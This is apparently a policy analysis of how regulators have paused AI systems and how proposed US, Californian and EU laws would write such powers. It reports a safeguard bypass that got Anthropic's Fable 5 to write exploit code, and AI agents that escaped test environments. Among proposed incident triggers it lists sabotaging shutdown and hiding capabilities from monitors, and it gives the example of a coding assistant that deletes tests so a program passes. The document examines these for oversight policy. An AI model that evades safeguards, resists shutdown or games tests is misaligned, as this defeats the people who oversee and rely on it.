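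Companies cannot be relied on to publish this information themselves. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites an internal analysis from 2015, which found that drug companies had left out 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns when they announced that it had not approved their products. The FDA now publishes its letters refusing approval. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) summarises the agency's plans for further disclosure and does not mention counts of clinical holds.

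Publication can itself harm a company that has done nothing wrong. A Harvard Law Review article, *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), observed that agencies could cause this harm without any set standards or safeguards. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in its own *Adverse Agency Publicity* that agencies keep adverse announcements factual and accurate, and publicise pending cases against named parties only in limited circumstances. A regulator could follow this advice by publishing each order's details at once but withholding the recipient's name until the first review, unless people need the name to protect themselves.

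If a regulator rarely uses a power, the reversal rate will mean little for years. Suppose the regulator issues five orders and a perfectly accurate reviewer examines them all. Even if each order had a 45% chance of being unjustified, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that the reviewer would uphold all five. Until there are many more orders, the written reasons for each order and each refusal will be more informative than the reversal rate.

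## Pauses that regulators have already imposed on AI systems

Regulators have stopped AI systems too few times for a reversal rate to be meaningful. Anyone judging these pauses has to examine each one separately, asking what the regulator knew, which law it used, whether it heard the company first, and how the pause ended. The best-documented case is from June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

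### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

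On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

#### What the government knew

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

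The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It also objected that every AI company's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so the same standard would stop nearly all new models. This objection is serious because a regulator cannot use a trigger that every product meets to pick out the dangerous ones.

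Anthropic later tested eight other models and reports that all of them, including one of its own small, older models, could write the same demonstration code. If an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model, switching off Fable 5 prevented very little harm, even though cyberattacks can be destructive.

But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covered only what was in the Amazon report, so it could not rule out that a skilled attacker would get more from the same technique. Three days after the release, that was a reasonable worry. It could have justified a stop of a few days while government experts ran the comparison, but the order had no end date.

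Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He named this risk but did not explain why he thought the restrictions were necessary, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) notes.

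Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would fit the letter better than the Amazon report does, and would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and the repair Anthropic later described dealt with Amazon's technique.

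Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body (S&P Global, 2026).

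#### Whether Anthropic had a chance to answer

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of June 12. An administration official said that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Senior officials also described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A later Fortune article (2026) says Anthropic had no warning before the government demanded that it fix the bypass or withdraw the models.

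The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order. But in Axios's timeline, that deadline was set in the phone call, nearly four and a half hours before the order was issued.

By its own account, Anthropic had an afternoon's notice. Many recipients of pause orders get less, and a mine operator may get none. The lack of an explanation is harder to defend. The letter did not give the details, so Anthropic had to work out which report the government was relying on. A similar lack of notice helped make the New York jockey's exclusion unlawful. A private company already had the Amazon report, which weakens any argument the government could make that national security sometimes requires secrecy.

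#### The legal power

Commerce used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has fairly regularly used these letters to stop shipments of computer chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers, often in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

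The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries;
- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

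"Unacceptable risk" is a very loose trigger. It covers both the certainty and the severity of harm without setting a minimum for either, and it omits how soon the harm might occur. The regulation limits the countries concerned, but the order applied to foreign nationals from everywhere, so a Canadian nurse asking Fable 5 about a spreadsheet needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did.

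Using Fable 5 also probably does not count as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use Fable 5 send it questions and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

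The department had two possible answers. The first was that a foreign company can send a model vast numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, so access may eventually give away some of the technology. The second was that the replies themselves might count as technology if they contained information needed to build something already under export control. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible. The second answer could support a ban on dangerous replies, but it could support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those replies, so the legal argument depended on the disputed facts about the bypass.

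#### What a court could have reviewed

The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual review for arbitrary action. A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's legal authority. A judge could have considered whether access to a model is an export, but would have had little room to review whether the evidence about the bypass was sufficient.

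The export rules also allow an appeal within the department to Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS. If Anthropic could have used that appeal, it would have had to ask him to overrule his boss, who had signed the letter. No rule gave Anthropic a hearing by a fixed date.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the department had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

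Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge found its measures against the company unlawful (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The ruling did not concern the export order, but the earlier dispute led some observers to suspect that the order was a punishment. The order would have been easier to defend against that suspicion if the government had published its reasons.

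#### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). This second letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 came back before the model with more safeguards, which makes sense because its users were few and known to the government. The exemption for Anthropic's staff was overdue, because for two weeks the order had barred some of the people best placed to fix the problem from using the model.

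Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did say that about the old safeguards, the case for the order is weaker.

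On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to his letter, quoted in the Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases "for Mythos, Fable and future models", and report malicious activity.

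These terms covered much more than the bypass. The FDA does not ask for promises about a sponsor's next drug before it lifts a clinical hold. Anthropic had already been cooperating with the government and may have agreed willingly, but a company whose main new product is switched off would find it hard to refuse. Without stated conditions for lifting the order, nobody can tell which promises the department could properly have required.

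Other companies noticed, and OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government. As with suspended price changes, the threat of using these powers may be enough to get companies to cooperate.

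Two House members from each party had written to Lutnick while the models were still off. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what evidentiary threshold the department had applied, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would end the order and who would decide. It also asked whether other public models had the same capability. A well-drafted statute granting a pause power would settle most of these questions.

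### Cruise's driverless taxis

California has rules specifically for driverless cars. A manufacturer needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver and another to offer them to the public. In 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, held both permits, which allowed it to run driverless taxis in San Francisco.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The taxi's initial collision with her would have been hard for any driver to avoid, but a human driver would probably have got out to look before moving again.

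Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. The DMV said the footage ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the episode. The firm reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had internet trouble, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. It did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone.

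The DMV received the complete video on October 13 and suspended both of Cruise's permits on October 24, with immediate effect. The testing rule required the DMV to act immediately if a company's practices made that necessary "for the safety of persons on a public road". The DMV also found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which is a separate ground for suspension.

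The second ground made the order much easier to justify. One strange accident is weak evidence about a fleet that has driven millions of miles. But the DMV relied on Cruise to report how its cars behaved, and if it could not trust Cruise's account of this accident, it had less reason to trust the company's account of the others. The NRC had been in a similar position with FirstEnergy at Davis-Besse. California's rule let the DMV stop the cars because Cruise had misled it, without first proving what the account concealed.

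Cruise may not have intended to mislead, but the rule does not seem to require intent. A company could therefore lose its permit because of a bad internet connection and a timid presenter. That is harsh, though Cruise had ten days after the meeting to volunteer the missing fact by email.

Cruise had discussed the accident with the DMV but did not get a hearing before the suspension. It could still test its cars with a safety driver, so the stop was partial, like the FDA's partial holds. The DMV set no end date and told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country. No court ruled on the suspension. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the accident and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the next month, and Cruise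 never resumed service.

In 2026 the DMV adopted revised regulations that keep its power to suspend a permit immediately and add lesser restrictions. The department can limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they may drive. With these powers, it could have ordered Cruise's taxis to stay put after any collision until someone had checked underneath them, at a much lower *C* than a full suspension. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV. These notices give the department a source of evidence that originates with the police rather than the company.

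### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante had no power over AI as such, but the GDPR lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data. In urgent cases the Garante's president can issue such an order alone, and the board must then confirm it.

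The president did so on March 30, without first hearing from OpenAI. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, but most of the order concerned ongoing problems. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes made false statements about real people.

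None of this required much investigation, since anyone could see that the site lacked an age check. The evidence of a violation was therefore strong, but the Garante did not have to show an imminent hazard. EPA must show one before it suspends a pesticide. ChatGPT had been public for four months when the Garante issued the order, which would have been just as well founded in January.

The order required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not run a chatbot there without processing that data, so it blocked Italian users. On April 11 the Garante published a list of conditions, including a clearer privacy notice, ways for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check at sign-up. OpenAI met enough of them to return on April 28, four weeks after it left. Because the conditions were published, the end of this pause was much more predictable than the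 end of Anthropic's.

The Garante did not fine OpenAI until late 2024, when it ordered the company to pay €15 million and run a public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. By then the block had been over for almost three years, so neither ruling could help the users who had lost access. The annulment does not mean that the 2023 order was unjustified, because the court was reviewing a different decision.

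The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China, and gave the company 20 days to reply. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante called this answer completely unsatisfactory and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

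DeepSeek was therefore heard briefly before the order, but it damaged its own case by refusing to explain itself. Like an incomplete drug application, this refusal left the regulator without the information needed to judge the risk. Unlike the FDA, however, the Garante was dealing with a product already in use and a company with little to lose in Italy. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before the order, but the website remained accessible.

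The order had no expiry date, and no court seems to have published a ruling on it. Italy's competition authority, a separate body, investigated whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be false. It closed that case around the start of 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings, but this did not resolve the Garante's questions about data.

### Pauses on training

Two other regulators used data-protection law to stop companies from training AI on people's posts. In July 2024 Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The order was a preventive measure, which Brazilian law allows when waiting could cause serious damage that is hard to repair. The authority lifted the ban on August 30, after Meta had agreed to notify users, make it easier for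 them to refuse, and leave out the accounts of under-18s.

Brazil had a better reason to act early than Italy had. Once a company has trained a model on someone's photographs, they are hard to remove from it, so a ruling a year later might have been useless.

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts. Within days, X promised the court that it would suspend its use of the disputed data, and in September it made the promise permanent, so the judge never had to decide whether the commission was right. The stop came quickly even though X had a chance to answer in court before anything bound it, as an American employer would if the Secretary of Labor sought an order to stop dangerous work.

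### What the borrowed powers distorted

Only California used a power written for the technology it stopped. The Commerce Department and the data-protection authorities used laws written for other purposes, and those laws determined what their orders could cover.

Export controls depend on who receives something, so the Commerce Department's order divided Fable 5's users by nationality. That made little sense as a response to the bypass, which an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic could have verified users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order by leaving the model on for every US citizen with the bypass still open. The order stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not cut off only foreign users. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the related point that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods through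 chokepoints.

Using export law also led the department to act secretly, through a private letter. Such a letter is reasonable for stopping one shipment of chips without alerting the buyer, but it is a poor way to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, and rival companies could not tell from it what they had to avoid. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control based on technical features, which would at least apply to every company with a similar model.

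Data-protection law suited the Brazilian and Irish cases because the regulators were worried about personal data. It only partly suited the ChatGPT case. Blocking Italian users stopped OpenAI from collecting more of their data, but did not affect the data already in the model, which people elsewhere could still use. Anyone can also download some of DeepSeek's models and run them without sending the company data, so an order about the company's data processing does not cover those copies. If a model helped people break into computers without using personal data, the Garante would have no obvious ground to stop it.

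A new statute would not automatically stop regulators from borrowing older powers, because a regulator in a hurry might still prefer an older power whose conditions are easier to meet. A clause in the FRONTIER Act bill would make its own procedure exclusive.

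## How current proposals would write a pause power for frontier AI

In July 2026, two bipartisan pairs of US House members proposed powers to stop a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models. The *FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. California published a proposal for a state power in November, and the European Union already has a related power under its AI Act.

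Only the EU's power is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. In an August 6 interview reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu said Congress needed to pass his bill that year. In mid-November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still complaining about the lack of federal AI rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

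In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. He changed course in September 2026, after AI agents from leading companies escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reports that he ordered two state agencies to recommend new laws by November 16. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, has no legal force unless the legislature acts on it. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

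### What would justify an order

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this phrase in two steps. A *catastrophic risk* is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

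- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or a user.

The bill then defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording may be the most serious drafting mistake in the bill's pause power, because "present or impending" describes the risk and not the harm. Suppose tests show that a model could help someone build a weapon, but that the work would take at least three years. The risk exists today, so the Secretary could call it present and act before a hearing, even though the harm is years away. The trigger for coal mines requires that the harm would come before anyone could fix the problem,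 and the one for pesticides covers harm during the proceedings. The FRONTIER Act could copy either by requiring a catastrophe reasonably expected before the Secretary finished a hearing.

The bill is also vague about how sure the Secretary must be, since "foreseeable and material" sets no probability. That may be right, because harm on this scale can justify acting on a small chance of it. But stopping a widely used model could also cause large losses, and the bill's emergency provisions don't require the Secretary to weigh them. The bill does make this kind of comparison elsewhere, where it defines acceptable risk mitigation by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks.

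The bill's definition excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. In the June 2026 dispute over its models, Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could write the same code, so this exclusion would not have covered it. The company could still have argued that such help was already "publicly available" and so outside the first item in the list. The drafters probably wanted to stop each developer from excusing its own model by citing a rival's. As a result, the Secretary could stop one model while several equally dangerous ones keep running, which would prevent little harm.

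#### Incidents instead of forecasts

The AI Kill Switch Act requires something to have gone wrong already. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

- the AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
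- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Incidents during structured testing do not count. This includes *red-teaming*, in which testers in a controlled environment deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act on a laboratory test showing that a model can design a dangerous virus. The Secretary of Homeland Security could not act on that test, because nobody has yet used the model to design such a virus. It is usually easier, though, to prove that something has happened than to show that it is likely to.

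The incident list is also broad enough to include trivial events. If a customer asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, the assistant may delete the tests instead of fixing the program. On a literal reading, this counts as pursuing an unintended goal and gives the Secretary grounds for an order. The bill's only protection is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A better definition would require the unintended behaviour to create a risk of serious harm.

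Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a loss of control, or a model that deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. The Secretary could issue an order only if there was also an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. The objection is fair if small incidents warn of large ones. But it is often enough for the government to question the developer after a report, and a lower threshold for orders would discourage companies from looking for odd behaviour.

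#### California and Europe

California's proposal would require both a predicted harm and a failure by the developer before the state could intervene. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state could act on an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the developer would have the first responsibility to contain the problem, and that the state would step in only if the company could not or would not do so. Letting the developer act first makes use of its better knowledge of its own system, but officials may need several hours to learn that its attempt has failed.

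Press accounts differ on how strong the evidence would have to be. UA.News, relaying the Anadolu news agency, says "compelling", while others say "credible". Credible evidence is evidence a sensible person could believe, and the FDA can pause a clinical trial on "preliminary" evidence of a doctor's misconduct if it is credible. Compelling evidence leaves little room for doubt, and a regulator would find it hard to get in the first hours of an emergency. A legislator who turns the report into a bill should choose one word and define it, because a court would otherwise have to guess.

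The EU's power comes from Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, which took effect in August 2026. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, and demand access to it, if the Commission lacks sufficient information or needs to investigate a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 93 lets the Commission then request safety measures if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act does not expressly require a serious and substantiated concern for withdrawal, although withdrawal is the more drastic measure.

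A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would put a power to pause AI in a law that mainly concerns the computer systems behind essential services. The bill regulates the companies that run those systems, along with data centres and some technology suppliers. It does not regulate AI developers as such, so a pause power would need its own definition of whom it binds.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

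Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must consult a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but does not need that official's agreement. The Secretary could therefore stop a model that the Under Secretary considered safe, or allow a model to keep running that the Under Secretary considered dangerous.

The bill has two kinds of order. The Secretary can issue a *provisional order* on a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. The order must state its preliminary basis and describe the dangerous acts or circumstances with reasonable particularity. A *final order* can follow only if the Secretary makes a full written finding of the facts and the main reasons.

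The finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already "published methods bearing on the finding". The Secretary can therefore avoid assessments by not publishing any methods, which gives the department an incentive to leave its standards vague. A deadline for publishing the methods would remove that incentive. A provisional order does not require an assessment even if methods have been published, which is more reasonable because the department may have only hours to act.

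Much of the evidence would probably come from private inspectors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation and give it continuing access to their records and models. An organisation that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

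Such a referral would be an outside check on the evidence, like the grand jury in *Mallen*, but the Secretary could act without one. Requiring a referral in every case would be a mistake, because smaller developers would have no such inspector and an inspector might miss the danger. A better rule might set a shorter time limit for provisional orders that have no outside support.

The inspectors' independence is also uncertain. Rif Saurous, of the AI testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. According to CalMatters, the California report suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies. That would help if auditors no longer depended on companies to rehire them.

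Under the FDA's default, a new trial waits 30 days, and the agency can hold it because information is missing. None of these texts adopts that default. An AI developer could train and release a model without the Secretary's permission, and the Secretary would then need grounds to stop it. If the developer had not tested for some danger, the government might lack the evidence it needed. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem through reporting and inspection duties, but it does not make missing information a ground for an order.

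Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary may skip these steps only by determining in writing that the danger is too imminent for them, and must serve that explanation with the order. If the bill had been law in June, the Secretary would have had to hear Anthropic first or give it written reasons for not doing so, which a later reviewer could have checked. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require notice.

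### What an order could stop

The FRONTIER Act covers the development, deployment and internal use of a model, so the Secretary could stop a company from training a model it had never released, or from letting its own engineers use it. An order could also apply only to particular people, purposes or means of access, or only while certain safeguards are missing. With this power, the Commerce Department could have ordered Anthropic in June to keep Fable 5 offline until the company had closed the gap in its safeguards, instead of dividing users by nationality.

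An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of it and acted together with them, which could include a cloud company that knowingly kept a banned model running. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, any later model that the developer trained largely on the banned model's outputs. The aim is to prevent a company from renaming the model and carrying on. But developers often use one model to help train the next, so an order against a dangerous model could also stop work on a safer replacement. The Secretary should therefore address replacement models in each order.

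The AI Kill Switch Act lists actions that mostly concern a model in use: stopping it from producing answers, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts or shutting it down. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention training. The bill covers companies that offer a costly AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would probably not cover a model that a company uses only internally. It is less clear whether the company could evade the bill by delaying a release, because the Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule each year.

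This bill would require developers to maintain the technical means to stop their systems, because an order alone cannot ensure that a company is able to comply. But the bill also excuses a "technical defect" that leads to a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Under a literal reading, a company whose off switch failed during an emergency would not have violated the Act if it repaired the switch three weeks later. This exception should not apply to shutdown orders.

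California's report proposes more preparation. According to Al Bayan, developers would work with cloud providers on plans to halt training, disable AI agents and restrict access, and independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable. That difficulty would also limit any power a regulator had over a developer.

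The texts also differ in which companies they cover. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies to anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that such disagreements over scope can seem minor but have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

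### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

A provisional order binds as soon as the Secretary serves it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. The Secretary can replace it with a final order only while it is in force.

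No court may review a provisional order before there is a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. The table shows how this works, in days from service of the provisional order.

| Step | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order binds | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer asks for a hearing | Day 0 | Day 10 |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | Within days, if the Secretary moves fast | Day 40 |
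| Final order, if nobody asked for a hearing | Day 11 | Day 45 |
| Final order, after a hearing | Day of the hearing decision | 7 days after the decision, but no later than day 45 |
| Developer can sue | Day of the final order | Day 45, or never if there is no final order |
| Court sets a schedule, if the developer sues at once | Up to 10 days after the suit | Day 55 |
| Final order ends, unless renewed | 90 days after issue | Day 135 |

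A developer that wants to reach a court quickly should ask for a hearing immediately, since the final order can come sooner if the hearing is decided sooner. But the Secretary controls the pace, and one who wanted to avoid a judge could keep a model offline for 45 days and then let the order lapse. The developer could not challenge the order in court afterwards unless it had a constitutional claim. The Secretary could not repeat this on the same facts, because a second provisional order against similar activity requires "materially different" facts.

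If the developer has asked for a hearing and the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could replace it. Delay would therefore disadvantage the regulator, as it does under the surface-mining law but not under the FDA's rule on holds.

#### The hearing

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, so a court would probably look to the NRC's cases, where it means less than proof that the danger is more likely than not. If the court also read the evidence in the regulator's favour, as the NRC does, the developer would struggle to win on disputed facts.

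The developer gets better access to the evidence than an NRC licensee. The Secretary must give the developer any technical assessment and "all information" behind the order. The bill makes no exception for secrets, although it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. A Secretary with intelligence from a human source would have to disclose it to the developer, base the order on something else, or risk breaking the rule. A future version of the bill might let a security-cleared lawyer see such material on the developer's behalf.

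The hearing is less independent than the NRC's. The Secretary may choose the officer who conducts it, and the bill does not require that officer to be a judge or to have had no part in the case. A standing panel with its own technical experts, like the NRC's licensing boards, would cost more but would make a decision in the government's favour more convincing.

#### Lifting and renewal

Every order must state the conditions for ending it and, if the developer could remove the danger, explain how. The Secretary must rescind the order if those conditions are met or the risk is no longer imminent. A developer can request rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days, while the hearing might take until day 40. A well-advised developer would probably request both on the first day. However, the bill does not specify who has the burden of proof on a request to rescind, so the hearing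 may still be the better chance to contest weak evidence.

These provisions would have limited what the Commerce Department could demand from Anthropic. If the Secretary had listed the conditions at the start, it would have been harder to ask later for promises about future models.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time, and the developer can challenge the renewal in court. But the bill provides a hearing only on a provisional order, so a developer whose model has been offline for a year would not get another hearing. It would have to sue or ask for the order to be rescinded.

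A federal district judge in Washington would decide whether a final order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The judge would have to expedite the case but would have no deadline to rule. The order would stay in effect during the lawsuit unless the judge suspended it.

### How the other procedures compare

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | California report | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
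| Notice first | Yes, unless the danger is too imminent | Not required | Developer acts first | Normally at least 10 working days to respond |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | Until the imminent danger has passed | No fixed limit |
| First chance to object after the order | Hearing request within 10 days | Petition within 48 hours | Court challenge | Court challenge |
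| Court review | After a final order | Any time in the first 60 days | While the order stands | Does not suspend the measure automatically |
| Duty to lift | Yes | None stated | Yes | None stated |

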